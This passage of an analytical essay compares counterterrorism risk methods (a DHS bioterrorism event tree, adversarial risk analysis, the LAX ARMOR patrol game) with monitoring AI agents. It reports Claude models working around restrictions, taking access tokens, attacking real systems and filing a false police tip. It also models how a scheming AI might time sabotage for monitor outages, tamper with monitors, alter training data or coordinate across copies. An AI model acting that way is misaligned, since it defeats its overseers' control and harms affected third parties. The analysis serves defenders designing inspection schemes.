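### Adaptation through reasoning

A model that has information about a defense could also adapt to it during a task, without further training. Suppose an agent is trying to copy files to an unapproved server and reads in its instructions that a monitor checks all outgoing email. It could use a file-sharing service instead, even if it had never done so before. Terrorist planners adapt in a similar way, and both need a goal that lasts long enough to plan for and some knowledge of the defense.

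The two kinds of adaptation are connected, because training can select for the habit of reasoning about graders and monitors. But a model might also learn about the defenses against it elsewhere and use that knowledge only after training. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested that an AI might protect its goals only from threats it meets in testing or use, such as an evaluation that could lead to its retraining. The AI could then behave especially well in that evaluation without ever having reasoned about reward.

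Developers need to know which kind of adaptation they face, because the remedies differ. If selection is the cause, they can improve the grader or change the mix of tasks. If the model is reasoning about the monitor, they can restrict what it learns about the monitor or make the checks less predictable. They could test for this by telling a model about a new monitor and seeing whether its behavior changes at once. Selection can't explain a change that happens without further training, but an honest model might also change its behavior to comply with what it takes to be a new rule.

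### Which adaptations an AI could make

Substitution has a clear AI counterpart. If a company penalizes a coding model for altering tests, the model may start writing programs that recognize the test and return the expected answer. Hiding is at least as likely, since selection can strengthen whatever the grader overlooks, as the example of the silent cheat shows. The agent that switched from email to file sharing avoided a defense while keeping the same goal.

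A model that can access the monitor's settings could attack the defense itself. Training would be less likely to produce this by selection alone, because it could reinforce tampering only if the model sometimes tampered with a monitor during training and got away with it. A model that reasons about the monitor could work out how to tamper with it without having done so before.

A terrorist group that loses four teams out of five has lost people, weapons and perhaps the safe house they came from, whereas a model can fail and try again with all its abilities intact. The model may therefore have less reason to stick to proven methods. But if one copy is caught, that could expose all the others, since the company may retrain or withdraw them all. A schemer that understood this might be more cautious than any terrorist group.

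Reorganizing is the response that depends most on a group. Terrorists recruit specialists, replace leaders and pass on what they have learned, and arrests can remove experience that took years to build. Shutting down one copy of a model removes no knowledge from the others, but one copy's discovery doesn't reach the rest unless they share notes or the company trains on the result. Teams of AI agents could divide up work in ways that resemble reorganization, but they wouldn't need to recruit anyone from outside.

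Jackson and colleagues' way of estimating terrorists' preferences applies only partly to AI models. A company can change a safeguard and record what the model does over thousands of trials, so it can build a record of past responses much faster than a historian of al-Qa'ida can. A model's statements to its developers about its preferences are weaker evidence than the jihadists' posts, which were at least written largely for other jihadists. The nearest equivalent to a seized document is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but penalizing bad reasoning when it is visible can teach a model to hide it.

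Enders and Sandler's approach is useful mainly as a reminder to measure the misbehavior that a safeguard doesn't target. Their time-series method would be hard to copy, because it needs years of recorded attacks, and an AI company may replace its model within months. But the company can run an experiment they couldn't, by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with a new penalty and one without, and comparing how often each misbehaves in other ways. If the penalty makes things worse, the company can go back to the earlier version. The comparison covers only what the testers can see, though, and both copies might behave equally well if they recognize the test.

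Terrorists and AI models also differ in how quickly their behavior can change. Terrorist groups could decide separately whether to give up hijacking, so defenders had some chance to notice the early cases and respond. A training update can give every copy of a model that receives it the new behavior from the day of release.

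## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment and its critics

Officials who plan for biological attacks have very few past attacks to study, unlike Enders and Sandler, who could count the kidnappings that followed the introduction of metal detectors. In 2006, DHS therefore asked specialists to estimate how likely terrorists were to make each choice leading to an attack. A committee of scientists concluded that this method treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures.

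### An event tree for a biological attack

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefense spending. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, carried out the first assessment. It covered 27 natural pathogens and one engineered one, an anthrax strain resistant to several drugs (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*).

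The assessment was built around an event tree, a diagram engineers use to study accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. The tree branches wherever events could go more than one way, and each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events. The analyst multiplies this by the harm at the end of the path, then adds the results for all the paths to get the expected harm.

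The DHS event tree had 18 stages, and several of them represented decisions, such as which target to attack and which pathogen to use. In a reactor's event tree, a branch might instead represent a pump that fails or a valve that sticks. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities. Computer models estimated the casualties, and DHS ranked the pathogens by the resulting risk.

### What the committee found

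At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment and reported in 2008. Its main objection, in the National Academies chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, was that the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much damage each decision would do. Terrorists choose targets and weapons largely for the damage they expect to cause.

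Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, use September 11 to illustrate the problem. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qa'ida choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to it choosing planes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

That argument is only partly right. A long event tree gives each path a tiny probability, but it also has many paths. With five stages and ten equally likely options at each, every path has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but there are 100,000 paths, so their probabilities sum to 1. It is a mistake to average over all the paths when the attacker is looking for the most damaging one, but the tiny probabilities are not a mistake in themselves.

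The committee also found mathematical errors and needless complexity. The smallpox model tracked every route by which the disease could spread, although nobody had the data to support this. Officials couldn't easily use the tool to compare defenses. The committee concluded that the rankings were probably skewed by an unknown amount. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults, and not to extend the method to chemical or radioactive weapons. DHS produced an updated version in 2008, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes would have altered the committee's judgment.

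The committee proposed three alternatives, all of which calculate the terrorists' choices instead of asking experts how likely each choice is. The simplest keeps the tree but has the attacker take the most damaging branch at every decision, using probabilities only for events that are actually uncertain. In the second, the defender invests in visible defenses, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The third uses game theory and repeats the calculation with many randomly drawn estimates of the damage, counting how often each decision is best.

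### Two routes of attack

A small example shows how much the attacker's choice can matter. An attacker can use route X, which does 100 units of harm if it succeeds, or route Y, which does 80. Each succeeds half the time, and experts expect the attacker to use X in 80 percent of attacks. The expected harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 plus 0.2 × 0.5 × 80, or 48. A defense that cuts X's chance of success to 10 percent seems to reduce the expected harm by 32, to 16.

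But if the attacker always picks the route with the higher expected harm, the attacker uses X before the defense, when the expected harm is 50 for X and 40 for Y. The defense lowers X to 10, so the attacker switches to Y. The defense therefore reduces expected harm by only 10, less than a third of the reduction estimated with the event tree.

This could lead the defender to buy the wrong defense. Suppose the same money could instead cut the chance of success on both routes to 25 percent. The event tree would give an expected harm of 24, which looks worse than the 16 from defending X alone. But if the attacker chooses the route, the expected harm is 25 with both routes protected and 40 with only X defended.

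### The dispute over expert probabilities

Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended probabilistic analysis of terrorism in a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They called expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the person giving it currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011) quote these central claims in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

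This defense is partly right. The experts' 80 percent for route X describes their own uncertainty and doesn't imply that they think the attacker chooses at random. If they learn that the defender has protected X, they can lower the figure to zero, and the event tree then gives the correct answer of 40. But they would have to revise their estimates again for every defense or combination of defenses under consideration, and at every stage where it might affect the terrorists' choices.

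Brown and Cox object that the attacker acts on its own information, which may differ from the experts' and may even include their estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too unlikely to work. The two attacks the experts called most likely then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even one from a random number generator.

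Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the whole problem, because the attacker may do its own research. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting deaths from that attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

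An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B. Protecting heavily against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, then four times in ten it will learn that B would fail and try A instead. In that case, protecting against both saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting heavily against B still saves 540,000. The better defense therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, even when the defender's information about the two attacks stays the same.

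By Brown and Cox's own numbers, the defender seems worse off when the attacker can research both attacks. The attacker then succeeds 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when it can do no research. It holds back in the other 28 percent of cases, where neither attack would work. Brown and Cox call this scenario the lowest risk to the defender, since it is the only one in which there may be no attack. But the attacker is only skipping attempts that would fail, so a fall in the number of attacks can be a bad sign.

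Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization for a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out. The defender lists the attack probabilities that are consistent with what it knows, then picks the defense whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here the defender would protect against both attacks, which loses at most 144,000 lives on average, compared with as many as 342,000 if it protected only against B.

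### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a less pessimistic approach. The analyst estimates what the attacker wants and knows, expresses the uncertainty as probabilities, and then calculates what the attacker will do. David Banks, a statistician on the committee, published a general version with David Ríos Insua and Jesús Ríos in 2009.

The analyst starts with the defender's problem, listing the possible defenses and the harm each attack would do under each one. To choose a defense, the defender also needs to know how likely each attack would be once that defense is in place.

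To get those probabilities, the analyst works through the attacker's problem as the defender sees it. In the two-route example, the attacker multiplies each route's chance of success by what success is worth to it, then chooses the route with the higher result. Suppose the defender believes that success on X is worth 100 to the attacker and that success on Y is worth between 20 and 120, with every value in that range equally likely.

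The analyst then draws many values from this range, finds the attacker's best choice for each, and counts how often the attacker chooses each option. Without a defense, the attacker prefers X whenever it values Y at less than 100, which happens in 80 percent of draws. This matches the experts' original figure but, unlike that figure, changes with the defense. If the defense reduces X's chance of success to 10 percent, X is worth only 10 to the attacker. Y is worth at least that much in every draw, so the attacker switches to Y and the expected harm is 40.

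The table compares the expected harm under three assumptions about the attacker.

| Defense | Fixed expert probabilities | Attacker maximizes harm | Attacker's values uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| X succeeds 30% of the time | 32 | 40 | 36 |
| X succeeds 10% of the time | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Both succeed 25% of the time | 24 | 25 | 24 |

With uncertain values, the stronger defense of X does worse than the weaker one. Under the weaker defense, where an attack on X has a 30 percent chance of success, X still attracts 40 percent of attacks, and those attacks do less harm on average than they would on Y. Under the stronger defense, all attacks go to Y.

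An attacker whose values are uncertain never does more harm than one who maximizes harm. This agrees with the committee's point that a defender can safely assume the worst about an attacker's aims, because an attacker with other aims will do less of the damage the defender is trying to prevent.

Adversarial risk analysis differs from standard game theory in what it assumes the two sides know. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. To find one, they typically assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, or at least that both agree on the probabilities of the possible payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis is used to advise only the defender and needs only the defender's beliefs. If the attacker sees the defense before acting, as in the Stackelberg games used to plan patrols at Los Angeles airport, the defender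 can calculate the response. If the attacker has to guess, the defender must model the attacker's guess about the defender, which may depend on the attacker's view of the defender's own model, and so on until the analyst chooses to stop the regress.

The method also depends on difficult expert judgments about what the attacker wants, what it believes about its chances, what it could find out first, and whether it looks for the best option or settles for a good one. Brown and Cox say that expert forecasts of what adversaries will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. An attacker's aims may be easier to research, but a wrong answer can still badly mislead the defender, who may have no way to check it. If the attacker in the example actually valued Y at less than 20, it would keep using X even after the stronger defense, and the expected harm would fall from 50 to 10 rather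 than to 40.

### What AI incidents can show

Expert probabilities and past frequencies work better for AI behavior that resembles error. A model that misreads a date format will probably do so about as often whether or not it is monitored, so a company can divide the number of failures by the number of tasks and use the result in an event tree.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of misbehavior by its Claude models. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

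In one case that looks much like an error, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on July 18 through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached officers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic could measure how often its models submit such forms, add the missing instruction, and measure again.

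Most of the other cases are less like a faulty pump. Anthropic calls them "persistence", meaning that when a model can't complete its task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Such a model is already responding to a defense, even if it has no goal of its own and hides nothing. If the company closes one route, the old rate may not predict how often the model finds another. But the company can measure the new rate, because a merely persistent model has no reason to behave better when watched.

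Counts are most useful when the number of attempts is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. The rate applies only to similar conditions. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

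Combining different kinds of cases can also mislead. In a record invented by Brown and Cox, attack B was nearly twice as likely to succeed as attack A, both among skilled attackers and among unskilled ones. But skilled attackers mostly tried A and unskilled ones mostly tried B, so A succeeded 46 percent of the time overall and B only 11 percent, which makes A look like the weak point. A company that combines results from strong and weak AI models could choose the wrong safeguard for the same reason.

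Rare strategic acts are much harder to estimate from incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other cases as severe. If a search of the same size for deliberate sabotage found none, an analyst could use a standard rule of thumb to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 3 divided by the number of transcripts, or about 1 in 160 million.

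That would be excellent evidence about misread dates but weak evidence about scheming. The rule assumes that the search would have recognized any sabotage it came across, but a schemer would try to disguise its sabotage. Even without a schemer, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins, and the company took ten weeks to discover the false police tip. The rule also assumes that future opportunities will resemble past ones, but a schemer might be waiting for a better opportunity than any it has had.

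Incidents may not reveal a model's intent either. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Further tests suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic still found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In October, it said that the false tip seemed to be example content rather than an attempt to mislead anyone, but that its view of these cases might change.

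### Modeling a schemer's decision

A schemer's decision might depend heavily on how much it would lose by getting caught. Suppose a scheming model gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 9 if it is caught, because the company would retrain it and remove its goal. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. On ordinary tasks the model puts that chance at 50 percent and behaves well, so even a million of them would show no attempts. During a server migration, when some monitors are offline, it puts the chance at 98 percent and acts. A model that lost nothing by getting caught would try much more often and would soon show up in the incident counts. The counts are therefore least informative about the most careful schemers.

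An AI company can at least run experiments on a model's decisions, which no terrorism analyst could do with al-Qa'ida's. For its September assessment, Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the transcripts after changing the evidence in front of them. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when added clues showed that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 continued when given stronger evidence that its targets were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model that had called off its attack in the original incident carried on in most of the reruns. These experiments measure how a model's choice depends on its information, which adversarial risk analysts usually have to guess. They are less reliable for a schemer, which could choose differently if it recognized the rerun as a test.

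The schemer's values are harder to estimate. The committee could cite a captured al-Qa'ida training manual as evidence that the group wanted to maximize damage. Nobody has a comparable document for a scheming AI, which might want to avoid retraining, obtain computing power, or do something its developers haven't considered. A company could assume that the model wants to do as much harm as possible, but this assumption is safe only for the kinds of harm the company measures. If the company measures only data theft, it may leave the model an easy way to sabotage safety research.

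The committee advised DHS to simplify the event tree by removing the stage that dealt with multiple attacks. That would be unwise for AI, because copies of a model may all reach the same decision. The Opus 4.7 incident in Anthropic's September assessment consisted of four separate runs that all attacked the same real company.

The committee also suggested keeping a countermeasure secret if learning about it would change the attacker's choice of attack. Otherwise, there is little point in hiding it. An AI company could apply the same rule to its monitors, provided it can keep the details out of the model's training data and the systems the model works on.

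A company that can't estimate a model's values could still use robust optimization to find the safeguards with the smallest worst-case loss. In the two-route example, that means protecting both routes. But the calculation covers only the routes on the company's list, and a model that is better than its overseers at finding software flaws may find others.

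## Game theory in the patrols of Los Angeles airport

The committee that reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment wanted analysts to calculate how an attacker would respond to each defense. When it reported in 2008, police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) were already using a program that did this. Researchers at the University of Southern California had developed it with the police and called it ARMOR, for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes. It began producing random schedules for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport in August 2007, and for dog patrols in the terminals that November.

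The police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal. Before ARMOR, they alternated their checkpoints, so that one open today would be closed tomorrow (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). An attacker who noticed the pattern could wait a day. James Butts, who headed law enforcement for the city's airports, said that terrorists might watch a target for 18 to 36 months (Jackson 2008, *LAX goes reliably random*). Officers could not easily make the schedule unpredictable themselves, because people are bad at making up random sequences.

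### Committing to a random schedule

ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds after observing it. The police commit to odds, such as a 30 percent chance of a checkpoint on a certain road on a weekday morning. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn the odds but can't tell where tomorrow's checkpoint will be. Each day's random draw serves as the key in Kerckhoffs's sense, the part that must stay secret even if the attacker knows the odds.

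Committing first can be an advantage even though the other side sees the commitment. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) give an abstract example in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. Suppose a leader picks red or blue while a follower picks left or right, and red gives the leader one point more than blue whatever the follower does. If both choose at once, the follower expects red and picks left, its best reply to red, so the leader gets 2 points. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between red and blue, right becomes the follower's better choice, and the leader averages 3.5.

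In ARMOR, the police choose which combination of roads to put checkpoints on, and the attacker chooses one road or decides not to attack. Each pair of choices has one payoff for the police and another for the attacker, based on the chance of catching the attacker, the damage an attack by that road could do, and the attacker's abilities. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that airport security experts supplied the payoffs, which ultimately reflect the number of lives at risk. The game isn't zero-sum (one side's gain isn't always the other side's equal loss), because even an attacker who fails may gain publicity.

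The police don't know whether they face a well-funded terrorist, a smuggler or an amateur. ARMOR therefore has a separate table of payoffs for each type of attacker, and a probability that the police face that type. This makes it a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The program finds the odds x that maximize

Σ pₗ Rₗ(x, jₗ)

Here pₗ is the probability of attacker type l, jₗ is the attack this type prefers once it knows x, and Rₗ is the average payoff to the police.

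Earlier methods merged all the attacker types into a single attacker with an option for every combination of their choices. With four types and eight terminals, that attacker has 8⁴, or 4,096, options. ARMOR's algorithm keeps the types separate. Pita and colleagues tested it on a week of dog patrols, with 784 possible deployments. It solved the problem with four types, the minimum set by the police, within 80 seconds, while an earlier method could not get beyond two types in 20 minutes.

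### Two terminals and one patrol

Suppose one patrol can guard either terminal A or terminal B. An attacker gains 4 at an unguarded A and 1 at an unguarded B, and loses 1 if the patrol catches it. The game is zero-sum, so the airport loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol guards A with probability p, the attacker's average gain is:

- at A: 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p
- at B: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

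Guarding terminal A more often makes it less attractive to the attacker and makes B more attractive. The attacker picks the terminal with the higher expected gain, so the police do best when the two gains are equal. Setting 4 − 5p = 2p − 1 gives p = 5/7, and the attacker's expected gain is then 3/7, or about 0.43, at either terminal.

This schedule depends on having the attacker's values right. If the attacker values the terminals the other way round, it attacks B and gains 18/7.

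| Chance of guarding A | Attacker's gain if A is worth 4 and B is worth 1 | Attacker's gain if A is worth 1 and B is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5/7 | 0.43 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

An even split holds the worst case to 1.5, but it more than triples the attacker's gain if the original values were right.

The attacker gains 18/7 by its own values, but the airport may lose less. If the attacker has unusual preferences but the police have estimated the damage at each terminal correctly, the airport still loses only 3/7. It loses 18/7 if the police have misjudged the damage, perhaps because the attacker knows of a weakness at B that they have missed.

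A similar calculation works for several types of attacker. Suppose one attacker in five carries a weapon that would do 4 units of damage at B and only 1 at A. Under the 5/7 schedule, the airport then loses an average of 0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2 × 18/7, or 6/7. No other schedule does better until these attackers make up half of the total. Pita and colleagues found similar stability in ARMOR's schedules. In a test with two checkpoints and two types of attacker, the best odds did not change as the share of one type went from 10 to 90 percent. The police therefore didn't need to know exactly how common each type was, but they still needed to know the payoffs.

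### What the attacker sees, and how it breaks ties

Attackers may not watch as carefully as the model assumes. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) that surveillance can take a lot of resources and that undercover officers are hard to spot. An attacker who doesn't watch is in effect choosing at the same time as the police, and the police's best strategy in that game can be different, as in the red and blue example. Police who can't tell whether attackers are watching might not know which schedule to use.

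Korzhyk and colleagues largely resolved this problem for LAX. They proved that when each unit guards one target and any unit can guard any target, the Stackelberg schedule is also an equilibrium schedule for the game in which both sides choose simultaneously. The police can therefore use it whether or not attackers watch the patrols. The result can fail for air marshals, who have to fly round trips, though the exceptions were very rare in simulated games. It fails much more often if one attacker can hit several targets at once.

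Some events happen too rarely for attackers to learn how likely each patrol is. An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* gives the example of a marathon. For such events, a random patrol plan isn't necessarily better than the best fixed one.

At p = 5/7 the attacker does equally well at either terminal, so the model also needs a rule for ties. Analysts usually assume that the attacker picks the terminal that is better for the defender. In a zero-sum game this assumption is harmless, because the airport loses 3/7 either way. But suppose a successful attack on A would cost the airport 10 instead of 4, while the attacker's gains stay the same. The best schedule under this assumption is still 5/7, but now the airport loses 3/7 if the attacker picks B and 15/7 if it picks A.

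Bulinski, White and Nguyen proved in *Pure or Unstable* (June 2026) that this problem is typical. If the payoffs are random, then with probability 1 the best commitment either involves no randomness or is unstable, meaning that the attacker has another reply that is equally good for itself but worse for the defender. The defender can usually avoid the tie by moving slightly away from the optimum. If the patrol in the example guards A three-quarters of the time, the attacker prefers B by a quarter of a point, and the airport's loss rises only from 3/7 to 1/2. An attacker that miscalculated, or was willing to give up the quarter point, could still attack A and raise the airport's loss to 1.75.

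The theorem doesn't strictly cover ARMOR, because its payoffs repeat in a way that random payoffs would not. The damage at a terminal depends only on whether that terminal has a guard, so the same values recur throughout the table. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, had tested the dog patrols directly and found that the police's expected payoff was similar whether attackers broke ties in the police's favor, against them or at random.

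### Evidence that the schedules work

ARMOR's developers, who also carried out most of its evaluations, first compared its schedules with uniform ones, which gave every option the same chance. On one Friday, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37, while six teams on the uniform schedule scored −1.47. Pita and colleagues calculated these scores from ARMOR's own payoffs, against an attacker who behaves as ARMOR assumes, so with equal resources ARMOR could not have scored lower than the uniform schedule. The comparison of three teams with six indicates how large the benefit is if the payoffs are right, but it does not test whether the payoffs are right.

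Taylor and colleagues list seven checkpoint stops in January 2009 in which police found guns, including 22 in one car. Perrault and colleagues report a significant increase in gun and drug seizures after ARMOR's introduction. However, the police had previously run one checkpoint a day and now had the budget for several. ARMOR also took away much of the officers' discretion over which cars to search. These changes could have increased seizures under any schedule, and nobody knows how many guns got past the checkpoints. In their earlier paper, Pita and colleagues warned that the arrests did not come from a controlled experiment.

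Seizures are a poor measure of whether patrols prevent terrorist attacks, but attacks are too rare to show whether the program works. An airport that would normally expect one attempt every ten years has a 37 percent chance of a decade with none, even without a new program. Taylor and colleagues add that nobody can directly measure deterrence, because that would require counting the attacks that people decided not to make. Switching ARMOR on and off to compare results would be impractical at best and could be unethical.

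Laboratory games avoid these problems by using volunteers as attackers. In one, players acted as pirates seeking treasure and earned money based on their performance. Taylor and colleagues report that ARMOR's schedules outperformed uniform ones whether players knew the odds perfectly, partly or not at all. This result supports the assumption about observation better than the seizures do, though a volunteer playing for small sums may not reason like a terrorist.

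People don't always choose the best option, so later systems allowed for mistakes. The US Coast Guard's PROTECT, in use at the port of Boston from April 2011 and later at other ports, is based on a model called quantal response. The probability of attacking target i is proportional to

exp(λUᵢ)

where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain there and λ measures how closely it follows its own interests. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it settles on the best target.

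In the two-terminal game with λ = 1, the patrol can exploit such mistakes by guarding A 78 percent of the time. The attacker should then always choose B, for a gain of 0.56, but it still picks A 39 percent of the time and averages only 0.38. That is less than the 0.43 it would get under the 5/7 schedule. If the attacker makes no mistakes, however, it gains the full 0.56, and the airport is worse off than under the 5/7 schedule.

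*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reports that models of imperfect attackers improved defenders' results in laboratory games, against both novices and security experts. *Game Theory and Security* (Tambe, 2022) reports that PROTECT raised the defender's expected payoff at Boston by 350 percent, though that number, like ARMOR's scores, depends on the payoffs in the model. Perrault and colleagues say that the Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in the port after adopting PROTECT, without any additional boats or crews. A larger budget therefore can't explain the increase, as it might for the LAX figures, but the periods before and after adoption may have differed in other ways.

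The best field test was of patrols against fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro, which had no barriers and enough fare evaders to count. The first schedules failed because lost passengers and arrests kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers designed new ones that updated on smartphones. In a 21-day comparison in 2013, these game-theoretic schedules led to significantly more captures, warnings and recorded violations than random schedules that officers could adjust using what they knew of the day's conditions. Kraus, who worked on both systems, considers this the only true field evaluation of any of the deployed systems. However, the number of captures doesn't measure deterrence, because a schedule that deterred everyone would have produced none.

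Rangers also have plenty of data on poachers. At Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, they remove more than a thousand wire snares a year. Perrault and colleagues first extended the behavioral models from their public safety work to poaching, but these were only partly successful on data from another Ugandan park, Queen Elizabeth. Later machine-learning methods predicted poaching more accurately. In an eight-month test at Queen Elizabeth, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometer in areas the model rated high risk as in those it rated low risk. Tambe reports that rangers at a sanctuary in Cambodia found 521 snares a month in 2019 with the system, against 101 a month in 2018. The Ugandan test is stronger evidence because it compared areas over the same months. It shows that the model could predict where poachers would set snares, but not that patrols stopped them.

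### Random inspection of an AI

A company can inspect an AI agent's work at random without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose staff can carefully read 1 percent of its transcripts. If they choose the transcripts at random after the agent has finished, the agent may know the odds of being checked, but there is no schedule for it to steal in advance. Police can't wait that long to choose, because a checkpoint has to be in place before the car arrives.

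However, late inspection cannot stop a harmful action. A checkpoint can stop a weapon on its way in, but an employee who later reads that the agent corrupted a backup can only repair the damage and change the model. If that would be too late, staff have to inspect the action before it takes effect, and the company has to keep the draw secret until then.

The company can also concentrate its reading on the most dangerous tasks. If 2 percent of tasks involve its own monitoring systems and it spends half its reading on those, staff will read 25 percent of those tasks and about 0.5 percent of the rest. To set these weights, the company only needs to estimate how much harm the agent could do in each kind of task. It can then treat the game as zero-sum, which limits its expected loss whatever the agent wants. To do better, the company would have to estimate the agent's own payoffs, which is much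 harder than estimating a terrorist's.

The estimates of harm may be wrong too. For example, the company might guard its monitoring systems and treat work on training data as routine, while the agent quietly alters the data that will train the next model. This is the high-loss case in the table, where the patrol is mostly at the wrong terminal. The company could compromise by spreading part of its reading evenly. In the two-terminal game, guarding A 60 percent of the time limits the loss to 1 if the estimates are right and to 2 if they are reversed.

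Copies of a model may also act together, and Korzhyk and colleagues' reassuring result often fails when attackers do. An attacker that can strike both terminals at once gains 6/7 against the 5/7 schedule. The defender does best by guarding A four-fifths of the time, which reduces the gain to 0.6, still more than a single attacker could get.

Common misbehavior, like fare evasion, would be easy to study. If agents often cut corners, a company could compare two inspection schedules within weeks. Taylor and colleagues note that companies fighting fraud can try several detection methods on the same live data, and that people can often tell afterwards which cases were fraudulent. An AI company could run several monitors over the same transcripts, but it might never learn which transcripts contained well-hidden sabotage. It could also fit a model of the agent's mistakes from thousands of trials,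 though a schemer might make some of those mistakes on purpose.

### What could deter an AI

ARMOR's attackers have the option of staying home. In Pita and colleagues' calculations, one type of attacker gave up once the police had two checkpoints. Suppose an attacker gains g if it succeeds and loses c if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability q. Attacking doesn't pay if

q > g / (g + c)

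To deter an attacker that has as much to lose as to gain, inspectors need to catch more than half of all attempts. If the attacker would lose nine times what it could gain, like the schemer that waited for a server migration, catching one in ten is enough. If it has nothing to lose, inspectors need to catch every attempt.

An agent with no goals beyond its current task may have nothing to lose by getting caught. If inspectors independently stop 90 percent of attempts, an agent that tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. In the two-terminal game, an attacker that loses nothing when the patrol catches it can gain 0.8 against the best schedule, up from 0.43. Inspection can still stop individual attempts and alert the company that the model needs fixing.

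For a schemer with longer-term goals, retraining or withdrawal could be a real loss. With 25 percent inspection, that loss would have to be more than three times the gain from sabotage to deter the schemer. If staff recognize only half of the sabotage they see, the loss would have to be more than seven times the gain. For the tasks that staff read 0.5 percent of the time, it would have to be about 200 times the gain, even if they recognize all the sabotage they see.

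Deterrence also requires the schemer to believe the stated inspection rate. Terrorists can learn the rate by watching, but a model that starts each task with no memory of the last may know only what it picked up in training or from its instructions. The company could tell the model the rate, but the model might not believe it. Perrault and colleagues describe a similar problem with drones that flash a light to warn poachers that rangers may be coming. The drones can sometimes flash the light when no ranger is near, but if they do it too often, poachers ignore it.

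A schemer that is deterred keeps its goal and can still act later, when inspection may be weaker. The company could announce different inspection rates in different trials and compare the model's behavior, which the airport police could not do with attackers. Worse behavior at lower rates would be a warning. Unchanged behavior could mean that the model is honest or that it recognized the experiment.

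An inspector may also be able to choose the penalty. An and Tambe describe audit games, which Blocki and colleagues developed for organizations such as hospitals, where employees can open private records and auditors can check only some of the access logs. The auditor commits to both an inspection plan and a level of punishment. The model includes a loss to the auditor for severe punishment, because such punishment creates a hostile workplace and makes employees less productive. Without that loss, the auditor could deter everyone with rare inspections and an enormous penalty.

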